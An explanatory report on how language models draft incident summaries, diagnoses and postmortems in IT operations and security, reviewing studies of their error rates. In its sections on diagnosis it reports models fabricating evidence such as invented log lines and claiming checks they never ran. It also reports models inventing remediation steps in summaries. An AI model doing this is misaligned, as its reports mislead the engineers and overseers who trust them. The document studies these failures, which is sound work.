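# Labelling and human review of AI-generated text in incident response and IT operations

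## What language models write during an incident

In IT operations, an incident is an event that disrupts or degrades a service, or breaches its security, and calls for a response. For example, an online shop might stop taking payments, or an intruder might log in with a stolen password. The on-call engineer is the person whose turn it is to respond to automatic alerts. The equivalent role in security teams is the analyst in a security operations centre, who works through alerts about possible attacks.

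During an incident, people have to explain the alert, keep colleagues informed in a chat channel and tell customers what is going on. Afterwards they write a post-incident report, also called a postmortem, which explains what happened, why, and what will change. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do some of this writing at every stage, and some of what they write is false. On an engineer's screen, a generated statement (any single claim written by a language model) can look exactly like a verified finding (a claim that a named person or a defined test has checked against evidence).

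### An invented example: the payment failure

The rest of this report uses an invented incident as its running example. At 14:05, a team at an online shop deploys a new version of its payments service. At 14:10, the certificate that identifies the shop to its card processor expires. (A certificate is a small file that one computer uses to prove its identity to another before they exchange encrypted data.) The card processor starts refusing new connections, payment requests fail, and at 14:12 an alert reaches the on-call engineer. A language model analyses the data it has and writes that the 14:05 deployment caused the failures.

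The new version works, and rolling back to the old one would change nothing. The payments service's own log has contained a line about an expired certificate since 14:10, but that line was not in the model's input.

### From the alert to the report

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of 950 incident reports from five cloud systems, divides an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, followed by a post-incident report. Google (2024) similarly reviews its security incidents at closure, then continually works to improve the process.

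Detection begins with telemetry, the data a system records about itself. Logs are event messages, metrics are numbers tracked over time (such as the share of payments failing each minute), and traces record the path of one request from service to service. When a metric crosses a set limit, an alert fires, often with little context, so a model first writes an explanation of the alert. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a system at Google that intercepts an alert before any person sees it. The system has about two minutes to search monitoring data, logs and records of recent changes in parallel and attach a note to the alert with links to the source data. The note covers related anomalies, recent rollouts and similar past incidents, and sometimes suggests a cause.

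Triage means judging how serious a problem is and who should handle it. A new alert may be a symptom of a problem that a team is already working on. The agent described in AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, a user guide from Amazon's cloud business, compares each new alert with active investigations from roughly the past 20 minutes. If it links the alert to one of them, it sends its reasoning to the ticket and the chat channel.

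People keep joining the incident channel, and each of them has to catch up. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has a feature called *Incident AI* that gives each newcomer a private summary of the impact, contributing factors and remediation so far. It also gives everyone in the channel a final summary once the incident is resolved. Security analysts seem to want similar help. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to a model over ten months, and found that the analysts used it on demand to make sense of what they were looking at and to build context.

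Diagnoses are riskier to write. The main task in diagnosis is root cause analysis, which means finding the fault that started the incident. In a service built from many small programs, one failure sets off others, and Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* that the symptoms can appear far from the fault.

Feeding raw security logs to a model is impractical, according to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), and models are also slow relative to the pace that incident response demands. The usual solution is retrieval, in which a search step selects the material that looks most relevant and only that goes into the model's input. This material can include more than telemetry. Google's tools also look up similar past incidents, and Datadog's agent reads the alert message, the team's runbooks (written instructions for known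 problems) and earlier investigations of the same alert. The model doesn't receive anything the search step misses, such as the certificate line in the payment example.

Many diagnostic tools are now agents. An agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools, such as log queries, over several steps. Riddell and colleagues describe a common loop, in which the model writes out a thought, calls a tool, takes in the result and starts the next thought from there. On the payment failure the loop might run as follows:

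1. The agent asks for recent changes and gets back the 14:05 deployment.
2. It asks for the error rate minute by minute and gets a rise from 14:10.
3. The timing fits, so it names the deployment as the cause and stops, without ever querying the log for connection errors.

Vendors design against this sort of haste. Datadog's *Investigate Issues* describes an agent that forms hypotheses about the cause, queries telemetry to test them, and then either reaches a conclusion or marks the investigation inconclusive. AWS has published a showcase run in which an alarm about failing requests triggered its agent, which posted a full root cause analysis to Slack in under five minutes. According to the post, a recent code deployment had led to a database refusing writes. The post identified the change and suggested either adding capacity or rolling back to the previous version.

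The deployment did cause the problem in that demonstration. It is sensible to suspect a recent change first, so the mistake in the payment example is easy to make. People can also suggest this cause to the agent themselves. Datadog's documentation includes a sample prompt for investigating payment errors "since the deploy at 2pm".

Google's version shows the on-call engineer a single "incident hypothesis" and suggests steps for verifying it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10% in a controlled comparison. The result is useful, but it comes from the company that built the tool, and it doesn't show how often the hypothesis was wrong or how much time engineers lost on wrong ones.

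Mitigation means stopping the harm, sometimes well before anyone repairs the fault. At this stage, the model writes a plan. AWS's Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) proposes the exact operation, the resource it would affect and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person approves. Google's AI Operator needs approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents. NeuBird, a start-up, goes further, at least in its marketing. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a product launched at the start of December that gives an agent the role of incident commander, directing the whole response and bringing people in when their judgement is needed. The article is based on an interview with the company's president.

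Customers and managers want updates during an incident. Redmond Magazine's *Using LLMs in SecOps Without Handing AI the Keys* (2026) notes that security teams already use models to draft them. Security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described using models to write executive summaries that translate technical terms for readers who do not know them. One complained of the "significant amount of time" that analysts spend filling in report templates and summarising alerts, and some teams had also tried using a model to write the reports.

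Drafting post-incident reviews is now a standard product feature. Datadog offers six template fields that a model fills in: summary, customer impact, key timeline, system overview, lessons learned and action items. The resulting document starts with the status "Draft" and a named owner, according to Datadog's *Incident Postmortems*. PagerDuty (2026), whose software routes alerts to on-call staff, made its post-incident reviews generally available in its web interface in August. For customers of its AI package, a model drafts the reviews, including the root causes, which PagerDuty says lets teams finish a thorough review "in minutes".

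Datadog's engineers were more cautious when they first built such a tool. *How We Optimized LLM Use for Cost, Quality, and Safety* describes how they combined the incident's structured records with the Slack discussion to make a first draft for people to build on. They found that a naive approach gave unreliable results. They also worried about people no longer doing the writing, because engineers partly work out what happened by writing it down.

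Nearly all of these product descriptions come from the companies that sell or built the tools. They are good evidence that models now write this text, but only weak evidence that it is correct.

### Condensing, inferring and recommending

The texts above look alike, but writing them involves three different tasks.

Condensing means shortening a record that already contains the answer. If three engineers have agreed in the channel that payments began to fail at 14:10, the model only has to find that fact and repeat it accurately. Anyone with the record can check the result against it.

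A model infers when it states something that the record does not. No message in the channel gives the cause of the payment failure, so a model that names one is inferring it, and the cause it names may be right or wrong. Someone has to check the system to find out, because rereading the channel cannot confirm it.

To test models on this gap, Tran and colleagues took published incident reports, deleted any sentence that revealed the cause, and asked models to supply it. One report covered an incident on 18 July 2022, when Google's support customers could not attach files to their cases for five and a half hours. Google's engineers had traced the fault to a configuration change in a load balancer, the equipment that spreads traffic across servers. The model wrote that file uploading had failed, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". It correctly restated the symptom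 from the text it had been given, but its guess at the cause was generic and wrong. Tran and colleagues saw this pattern repeatedly. Root causes tend to take the form "A due to B", and models reproduce A but miss B. The model summarises A and infers B, but the grammar of the sentence doesn't show which part is inferred.

Recommending means proposing an action. A recommendation usually relies on an inferred cause, but it can succeed when the cause is wrong and fail when the cause is right, so it has to be judged separately. It can also contain nothing false and still be useless. For the file-upload incident, the model's proposed mitigation was to identify the root cause, implement a fix, keep users informed and hold a review afterwards, which would not have helped anyone at Google that day.

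In the payment example the generated texts might sort like this:

| Text | What the model writes | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Alert explanation, 14:14 | Payment errors are far above normal. One deployment in the past 15 minutes. | Condensing |
| Channel summary, 14:20 | Errors began at 14:10. Two engineers are investigating. | Condensing |
| Proposed cause, 14:22 | The 14:05 deployment caused the payment failures. | Inferring |
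| Proposed action, 14:23 | Roll back the payments service to the previous version. | Recommending |
| Status update, 14:30 | We have found the cause and are reversing a recent change. | Condensing a record that now includes the guess |
| Draft report, next day | Root cause: faulty deployment at 14:05. | Condensing or inferring, depending on what the channel holds by then |

Draft incident reports are hard to classify as either summary or inference. To fill in a "root cause" field, a model condenses the engineers' conclusion if they have reached one and infers a cause if they have not, and the template is the same either way. Product names are not much help in telling which the model has done. Datadog's "summary" includes contributing factors, although the company carefully distinguishes its investigating agent from a "summary engine" elsewhere.

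According to *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), older diagnostic software worked in separate steps, first detecting an anomaly in system data, then locating the failure and assigning it to a category. A language model can skip those intermediate steps and write a root cause report directly.

### Hallucination, omission and reasoning error

A hallucination is a generated statement that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. For example, a model might write that the payments log shows the new version running out of database connections when the log has no such line. Riddell and colleagues call this "fabricated evidence".

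A statement can be correct without being supported by the model's input. For example, a model might correctly guess "expired certificate" without having seen the log line. Tran and colleagues would count that answer as correct because they compare each prediction with the cause that the engineers published, and they use "hallucination" only for factual errors. A study that compared each statement with the model's input would count the same answer as an error.

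An omission is information the reader needed that the text leaves out. For example, an engineer might mention in the channel at 14:18 that a certificate renewal failed last week, and the 14:20 summary might not include it. Every sentence in the summary would be true, but a manager who read only the summary would miss the best clue available.

A reasoning error is a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence, even when the evidence is sound. For example, a model might conclude that a deployment at 14:05 caused errors that began at 14:10. Even if both times are correct, their order does not show that the deployment caused the errors. Riddell and colleagues, who compiled a list of 16 failures by reading agents' recorded reasoning, call this "spurious causal attribution". Other failures on their list could also occur during an incident, such as blaming the component that reported a symptom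 instead of the one that produced it, getting the order of events backwards, or settling on one hypothesis early and neglecting the rest.

A model can also decline to answer. At 14:22, with no log lines available, "inconclusive" would have been the right thing to write about the payment failure. Tran and colleagues label such responses "insufficient evidence" but count them as incorrect predictions, so a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that guesses wrong.

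These categories overlap in practice. The claim "The 14:05 deployment caused the payment failures" is a hallucination in the broad sense because it is false, but it is also the result of a reasoning error by the model. Tran and colleagues would have to choose one category for it. Hallucination rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared until it is clear what each study counted.

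## How often generated incident summaries are wrong

Models make mistakes even when summarizing a record that already contains the answer. Published error rates range from under 1% to nearly 60%, partly because researchers count different things.

### What a rate counts

Suppose each of a model's summaries contains ten claims, and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of the summaries contain at least one error.

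Real errors probably aren't independent, because a model that mixes up two servers early on is likely to get later claims about them wrong too. If 5% of the claims are wrong in 100 summaries of ten claims each, the 50 wrong claims could all be in five summaries or spread across 50, so anywhere from 5% to 50% of the summaries could contain an error. Someone forwarding a single summary to customers needs the rate per summary. The rate per claim is fairer for comparing two tools, since a longer summary has more chances to go wrong.

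The error rate also depends on how serious an error must be to count. A summary of the payment failure might put the first errors at 14:11 instead of 14:10, or say that the team has renewed the certificate when nobody has. A study that counts any error scores both the same.

Papers are not always consistent about what their error rates count. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2, an open-weight model, summarise 80 bug reports from Mozilla projects under three headings and explicitly told it not to invent information. Three people compared the results with the reports and labelled 47.9% incomplete and 12.3% fabricated. The abstract gives these figures as shares of summaries, while the introduction treats them as shares of summary segments. If a segment is the text under one heading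 and errors are independent, 12.3% per segment would mean that about a third of the summaries contained invented content. Summaries were limited to 90 or 180 tokens (words or parts of words), so some of the missing information may not have fit.

### Google's test on 50 real incidents

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) provides far better evidence. It reports a four-stage study with 18 Google security analysts, most of whom had more than ten years' experience.

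The study used 50 incidents that Google had closed in 2022 and 2023, ten each of five kinds: break-ins to cloud machines, hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. The early dates made it unlikely that a language model had been used on the tickets. Each ticket ended with a summary by the analyst who had worked on it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model, received everything in the ticket except that summary and wrote its own in two or three sentences.

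In the first stage, 15 analysts read a ticket and then saw the two summaries side by side, labelled only A and B, in random order. They picked the better one and explained why. Over 211 comparisons, they chose the human summary 128 times (61%) and the model's 83 times. The blinding seems to have worked, since one analyst complained of "hallucinations" in a human-written summary.

Kramer and colleagues then sorted the explanations by theme:

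| Theme | Counted against the AI summary | Counted in its favour over the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Length and level of detail | 35 (17%) | 23 (11%) |
| Readability | 5 (2%) | 29 (14%) |

The AI and human summaries were fairly even on omissions. Analysts credited the AI summary with useful detail slightly more often than they faulted it for leaving some out. The human summaries were clearly more accurate. Factual problems here are hallucinations in the broad sense, meaning anything in a summary that is imprecise, false or absent from the ticket.

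Some of the worst errors were made-up claims about remediation. One AI summary contained the claim that the "project owner is working to improve security measures", which appeared nowhere in the ticket. Another contained a false claim that the team was working with a manufacturer. Readers who believe such claims may stop worrying about a problem that nobody is fixing.

Other errors changed how bad the incident looked. One summary implied that the affected machine was running a machine-learning model, which made the machine seem more critical than it was. Another made the incident seem less serious by implying that security software had blocked some malware before it could run, when the first stage had run. The model also mistook an incident's codename for the name of the malware, and attributed a security analyst's advice to a support engineer. In one case it included a guess about how a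 key had leaked, although it was only supposed to summarize.

Omissions could matter as much as false statements. One AI summary of an incident with an exposed key didn't mention that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using the key, which is probably the first thing a company lawyer would ask about.

The model did worst on malware incidents. Analysts preferred the human summary in 79% of those comparisons and found important detail missing from the AI summary in 62%. For phishing and cryptocurrency mining, they preferred the human and AI summaries about equally often. The share of comparisons with factual complaints ranged from 34% for phishing to 51% for cloud break-ins, but those differences could be due to chance because there were only about 42 comparisons of each kind.

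### Correcting the drafts

The second stage measured errors in AI drafts more directly. Fifteen analysts wrote summaries of incidents they had not seen before, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. They edited 75 drafts and rated how much factual correction each had needed.

The error rate depends on how much correction counts as an error. The analyst reported making at least a little factual correction to 44 of the 75 drafts (59%), at least a moderate amount ("somewhat" or more) to 33 (44%), and "quite a bit" or "a great deal" to 20 (27%). No factual correction was needed for 27 drafts, and the analyst gave no answer for four. Missing detail was about as common as error, with 32 drafts (43%) needing at least a moderate amount added.

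One bad draft described the two affected users as employees when they were contractors. It also stated that one of them had been identified, when neither had, and that the ticket was closed because no action was needed, when it was closed for lack of data. All three errors were plausible, and only someone with the ticket open could have caught them.

The median edit changed 27% of the draft's text. In a quarter of the drafts, analysts changed less than 1% of the text, but some deleted the whole draft and started again.

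Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five if drafts made no difference). Reading the ticket may have taken up most of the time in both cases. An analyst who had just worked on the incident would not need to read it, so the saving in real use could be larger or smaller. The analysts rated editing easier than starting from scratch for 36 drafts and harder for 13.

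In a follow-up survey of 13 analysts, seven preferred to work from AI drafts and five preferred to write alone. They split evenly on quality, five to five, with three seeing no difference. The main complaint was the extra work of checking facts. One analyst also valued writing the summary as a chance to confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions. Datadog's engineers had much the same worry about postmortems.

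In the last stage, two analysts who had not taken part earlier each compared the 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. In the 150 comparisons, they preferred the edited draft 116 times (77%) and the human original 17 times (11%), and rated the two about equal the other 17 times.

### How far to trust these figures

The 42% figure is the share of comparisons in which an analyst mentioned a factual problem while explaining a preference, not the share of AI summaries that contained an error. There were only 50 AI summaries, and about four analysts saw each one. The figure leaves out errors that an analyst overlooked or didn't mention, so the true share of summaries with some error could well be higher. The 59% from the editing stage, where the researchers asked about errors outright, also suggests this.

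The 4% for human summaries is probably low too. The published codebook, which lists the themes the researchers used to sort responses, has an entry for inaccurate information in the AI summary but none for the human one. The researchers also could not open the confidential tickets, so they had to rely on the analysts' judgment of what was true. These limitations cannot explain the whole gap between 42% and 4%, but they make the ten-to-one ratio unreliable.

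The study did not count individual claims. If a summary of two or three sentences makes about five claims and errors are independent, a 42% error rate per summary implies an error rate of roughly 10% per claim.

The prompt may have caused some of the omissions. It included instructions to write for a junior colleague and to avoid technical words, code and dates, and analysts then complained that technical details were missing. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is also old. It was what the team could use on confidential tickets in 2024, and Kramer and colleagues expected newer models and better prompts to improve the results.

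The 77% result needs the most care because vendors would most like to quote it. It measures preference for the edited drafts, and nobody counted the errors left in them. The comparison also put the human-written originals at a slight disadvantage. Analysts wrote those during their daily work, perhaps in a hurry, while the edited drafts came from paid participants who had a list of what makes a good summary. In stage two, analysts also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions as the edited drafts. Comparing the edited drafts with those would have separated the model's help from the benefit of a careful second attempt, but the final stage did not use them.

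Readability may also have swayed the judges. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers read human and model summaries of laws, science papers and other general documents, and scored each quality separately on a five-point scale. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness to the source and on informativeness, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. The same workers still ranked the human summaries higher overall, so an overall judgement does not always favour the model. But it is a poor measure of accuracy, because it combines all of these qualities.

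This may be why an earlier trial at the same company had much more favourable results. Google reported in 2024 that security staff, who didn't know who had written which summaries, rated 50 model-written ones 10% higher than 50 human-written ones, and that drafting took 51% less time. It described the final prompt's output as "almost without any hallucinations". The prompts and possibly the models were different, so the two results need not conflict. But readers need the ticket to tell an invented remediation step from a real one. Kramer's analysts read it before judging, while Google does not mention raters doing so in its account of the earlier trial.

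Google found that the model failed obviously when the incident record was very short, making up most of the summary and getting key points wrong. Google then stopped using the model for records under 200 tokens and left those summaries to people.

Automatic grading can also overstate accuracy. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that writes case notes for Airbnb's support staff. GPT-4o scored its summaries at 99.6% for truthfulness, while human annotators scored model-generated summaries between 88% and 92%, depending on the language. That is one problem in 250 compared with about one in ten, but the scores come from different evaluations, so the gap is only a rough guide.

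The same annotators scored support staff's own notes at only 78% to 83%, below the model. Google's analysts found the opposite. Whether a model does worse than a person depends a good deal on the person, and Google's writers may take more care than a support worker with a queue of customers because their summaries go to auditors and lawyers.

### Copying facts out of finished reports

Finding the start time in an existing incident report is about as simple as summarising gets. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 public incident reports from AWS, Azure and Google Cloud (GCP) and labelled 460 of them by hand. They then asked six models to fill in fields such as the affected service and the start and end times. For the fields below, an answer counted as correct only if it matched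 the label exactly.

The best average was 95% on AWS reports, 81% on Azure and 77% on GCP. Individual fields varied much more. This table gives the highest score that any of the six models reached on each field:

| Field | AWS | Azure | GCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service name | 100% | 67% | 90% |
| Location | 99% | 71% | not tested |
| Start time | 96% | 100% | 65% |
| End time | 89% | 97% | 88% |
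| Service category | 91% | 67% | 68% |

Not all of the misses are factual errors, because exact matching also rejects correct answers given in the wrong form. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the AWS location 55% of the time with instructions alone and 97% with two worked examples in the prompt. The examples are unlikely to have made it that much better at reading the reports, so they probably showed it which form of the answer to give, such as "Ireland" instead of the region code "EU-WEST-1". Choosing the service category from a list is also partly a matter of judgement.

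The GCP start times are more worrying. No model got more than 65% of them right, and worked examples lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 65% to 50%. Format may be to blame here too, but a start time that is actually wrong can badly mislead readers about the cause of an incident. If a summary of the payment failure put the first errors at 14:06 instead of 14:10, the deployment at 14:05 would look like the cause, and the errors would no longer coincide with the certificate's expiry at 14:10.

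The newest models in this test, the 2025 releases Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not reliably better than the cheap ones. On Azure reports, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, though it was the cheapest of the six models.

### Measurements from 2026

One security study, *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026), measured how often individual claims were unsupported. The researchers staged simulated attacks on a test network, had LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, write reports about them, and compared each claim with the facts that their detection system had recorded. With ordinary prompting, 32% of claims had no match. The rate fell to 8% when the researchers laid the evidence out in fixed fields, told the model to stick to it, and had it rewrite any report that failed an automatic check. Even at 8%, a report with ten claims would have a 57% chance of containing at least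 one unsupported claim, if errors are independent.

These rates seem too high. Phan and colleagues also tested a template that copies the recorded facts into set sentences, and 28% of its output was marked unsupported. A template has little opportunity to invent anything, so the matching step probably rejected some correct statements. Their separate error analysis of 200 reports supports this, with invented events at only 5.2% for the template, compared with 21.4% for the model with ordinary prompting.

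The best source on how more recent models handle incident data is *SLS-Bench*, a benchmark from the monitoring company Dynatrace. Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) used a model to build a synthetic log, averaging 56,000 lines, and a reference summary from each of 90 published incident reports. The model under test gets only the log and has to describe the system, recount the incident phase by phase, and name the cause with supporting evidence. Two other models grade its summary against the reference on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means a "good match".

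GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored highest, at 0.73. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and most of the open-weight models scored below 0.3. The grade combines accuracy with completeness and structure, so a score of 0.73 does not mean that 27% of the statements were false. The graders also don't see the log, so including a true detail that the reference omits can lower the score.

The scores for separate parts of the task are more informative than the total. The strongest models came close to full marks for diagnosis, but levelled off between 0.7 and 0.8 on the timeline and on supporting their claims with log evidence. In the GPT-5.4 summaries with the weakest support, Iakovlev and colleagues found that the model had mostly left out or misread the critical evidence. In the payment example, such a summary would correctly blame the expired certificate but cite the wrong log line.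 An engineer who followed the citation might reject a correct answer.

The near-perfect diagnosis scores come from synthetic logs, each covering only the part of the system that matters to the incident. Each log therefore has much less unrelated noise than a real one, and it includes evidence of the cause. The models that Tran and colleagues tested had far less evidence and often made up a plausible cause.

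## How often generated diagnoses are wrong

A model writing a diagnosis usually has to infer the right answer, because nobody has recorded it yet. Published error rates for this task run from about 13% to over 90%. Some of the spread comes from the models, which have improved a lot since 2025, and the rest comes from differences between the tests. Some researchers give the model a short paragraph of text and others give it the system's telemetry, and they also differ in what they count as a correct answer.

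### Guessing from a report without the cause

In a test by Tran and colleagues, models supplied the cause and mitigation missing from published incident reports. The test shows what a model can work out from the text available early in an incident. The reports came from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and GPT-4.1 first shortened each one. The tested models received the short version and the incident's title, with no logs or metrics.

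Eight models took the test, and the researchers graded the answers of three by hand: GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 25 incidents from each of the five sources, which gave 375 predicted causes and 375 predicted mitigations. About 26% of each were correct. Adding up the published counts for the three models gives this breakdown:

| Grade | Causes | Mitigations |
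|---|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 7 | 8 |
| Correct but missing details | 90 | 82 |
| Correct in substance, with factual errors | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong, with factual errors | 84 | 177 |
| Wrong through faulty reasoning | 73 | 29 |
| Wrong for another reason | 103 | 66 |
| Declined to answer | 16 | 6 |
| **Total** | **375** | **375** |

Most of the correct answers were vague, and only seven of the 99 matched the published cause precisely. For the payment failure, "an authentication problem with the card processor" might be counted as correct but missing details, and the engineer would still have to find the expired certificate.

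Tran and colleagues labelled 86 of the causes (23%) and 184 of the mitigations (49%) as containing hallucinations, by which they mean factual errors. Each answer got only one label, so some answers in the "faulty reasoning" row may also contain invented facts. If "hallucination" meant any wrong answer, all 260 wrong causes (69%) would count.

The accuracy is low partly because the test removed the cause from the text, and what remained was sometimes not enough to identify it. Nothing in a description of failed file uploads points to a load balancer, for example, so a good engineer would have failed too. Tran and colleagues don't report how many of the 125 incidents a person could have diagnosed from the text, so 26% might be close to the best possible score or far below it.

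The models rarely declined to answer, which is harder to excuse. They had so little information that the right response would often have been that the report didn't contain the answer. They declined to name a cause in only 4% of cases and to propose a mitigation in under 2%. They gave about 16 wrong causes for every refusal to name one. GPT-4.1 never declined to propose a mitigation, and 76 of its 125 proposals were wrong.

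These models answered almost every time, often with something plausible, so an engineer would have to check every answer to find the quarter that were correct. A tool that was right equally often but gave no answer the rest of the time would save engineers some work.

### Why a wrong answer can score well

Grading hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use software to score how closely an answer resembles the published text. Two common measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. A third, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words.

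Suppose the published cause of a payment failure is "Payment requests to the card processor failed after a certificate expired," and a model generates "Payment requests to the card processor failed after a bad deployment." Nine of the model's 11 words match the reference, in the same order. The correct answer "An out-of-date certificate caused the outage" shares only two words with it, so a metric based on word overlap would score the wrong diagnosis higher. BERTScore is better at matching paraphrases, but the words that describe the symptom also raise its score.

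In the file-upload incident at Google, the model's answer and the published cause both described file uploads failing for users, and those matching words outweighed the few that named different causes. Stock phrases such as "The incident was resolved by" also raised the generic mitigation's score.

The scores for the whole test are just as uninformative. Average BERTScores for the predicted causes ranged from about 77 to 82 out of 100 across all eight models and five sources, but the three models that Tran and colleagues checked by hand were wrong about three-quarters of the time. Someone who saw only the scores might think the models were nearly right.

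Older results therefore need careful interpretation. Tran and colleagues report that the first researchers to try this task with language models, who worked on private incident data at Microsoft, also used similarity scores. Such scores make it hard to tell whether looking up similar past incidents, as many current products do, improves diagnoses. When Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the five most similar incidents as examples, its BERTScore for GitHub causes rose from 79.8 to 80.9. The model may have found more of the causes, or it may only have learned to write more like GitHub's engineers.

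### Diagnosing from alerts

Riddell and colleagues gave their models much more information. They used recorded faults from two test systems, 152 from MicroSS and 148 from a demonstration web shop called Online Boutique. Software filtered the telemetry for anomalies and turned them into a list of alerts. The models also had access to a map of each system showing how its parts depended on each other and which machines they ran on.

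Six open-weight models took part, ranging from 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. They worked in one of three ways:

- In a single pass, the model read everything at once and answered.
- In an act-and-observe loop, it investigated step by step with tools, like the agent in the payment example.
- In a plan-first loop, it wrote a plan, carried out the steps and revised the plan along the way.

The full experiment took 48,000 runs and 228 days of computing time.

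Models had to end each run with three ranked guesses. A guess was correct if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, had a correct guess among its three in 36% of MicroSS runs and 9% of Online Boutique runs, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. The model clearly got some useful information from the alerts, but all three of its guesses were wrong in most runs. Its first guess was correct in at most 31% of runs on MicroSS and 3.5% on Online Boutique.

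Much of the difference between the two systems probably comes from the number of possible answers. MicroSS has ten possible fault locations and five fault types, which makes 50 combinations. Online Boutique has 56 locations and 15 types, which makes 840. Large companies run systems with hundreds of components.

Models often got either the faulty component or the fault type right, but not both in the same guess. In the act-and-observe loop on Online Boutique, Qwen 3 32B named the right component in at least one of its three guesses 24% of the time and the right fault type 25% of the time, but it named both in the same guess only 9% of the time. A partly correct list would give an engineer some useful clues but no correct diagnosis.

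Letting the model investigate did not reliably improve its diagnoses. On MicroSS, Qwen 3 32B scored 36% in a single pass, 35% in the act-and-observe loop and 30% when it planned first. Small models did far worse when given more freedom to investigate. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, found the right component in 31% of single-pass runs but only 5% of plan-first runs, where it usually hit an error or ran out of steps before finishing.

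Riddell and colleagues also withheld one type of data at a time. The models were worse at finding the component without metrics, and worse at naming the type of fault without logs. The latter is expected from the payment example, where the certificate appears only in a log line. Removing traces often made the models more accurate. The many noisy trace alerts drew the models' attention to calls between services and away from other links, such as two services sharing a machine.

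### What goes wrong in the reasoning

To find out how often particular mistakes occurred, Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 read 3,073 of the recorded runs and mark any of the 16 failures on their list. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of these records as a check, and the agreement was high (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). Riddell (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the share of runs with each failure. Four of them matter most to someone reading a generated diagnosis:

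| Failure | Single pass | Act-and-observe loop | Plan-first loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Treating assumed tool output as fact | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Unsupported causal claim | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Anchoring on one explanation | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |

About half of the runs contained fabricated evidence, such as an invented log line. This figure probably overstates how often a model's best guess contains fabricated evidence, because GPT-5 marked a run if any of the three guesses had the failure. The task required three guesses even when the model had only one idea, and Riddell and colleagues noticed models struggling to come up with the second and third. The same caution applies to unsupported causal claims, the most common of the four types of failure.

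Treating assumed tool output as fact is less common but worse. The model makes up a query's result and then proceeds as if it had run the query. While investigating the payment failure, for example, an agent might write "certificates are valid" without checking them, and so rule out the real cause. This would look like a completed check to an engineer reading the agent's notes. The single-pass models had no tools, so they could not make this error.

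In the act-and-observe loop, runs with this failure were more likely than others to include a right answer. But in both loops they were much less likely to trace a valid path through the system from the fault to the symptoms. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses.

Anchoring, or settling on one explanation too early, was far more common in agents working in a loop than in a single pass. An agent that works in steps has more chances to anchor, but it also leaves a longer record in which a judge can notice it.

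Four kinds of bad reasoning were among the clearest signs of a wrong answer: anchoring, repeating steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and ignoring later evidence that contradicted a claim. In runs with any one of these, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. These associations don't show that the bad reasoning caused the wrong answers, because a difficult fault could cause both.

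Fabricated evidence was not among the strongest warning signs of a wrong diagnosis. A model can invent a log line and still name the right component, so catching an invented line shows that the diagnosis lacks support but not that it is wrong.

### Stronger models

Neither study provides much evidence about the best models of late 2026. The strongest model in Tran and colleagues' hand-graded sample was GPT-4.1, from 2025. Riddell and colleagues used only open-weight models, reasoning that companies should keep diagnostic data in-house for privacy and security.

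Scores on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a public benchmark, give an idea of the progress since then. The benchmark contains 335 failures from three business systems, with over 68 GB of telemetry. In January 2025, the best result was 11.3%, by an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *OpenRCA Leaderboard* on LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. An answer earns a point only if every element of the cause matches, so an answer with the right component but the wrong reason scores zero.

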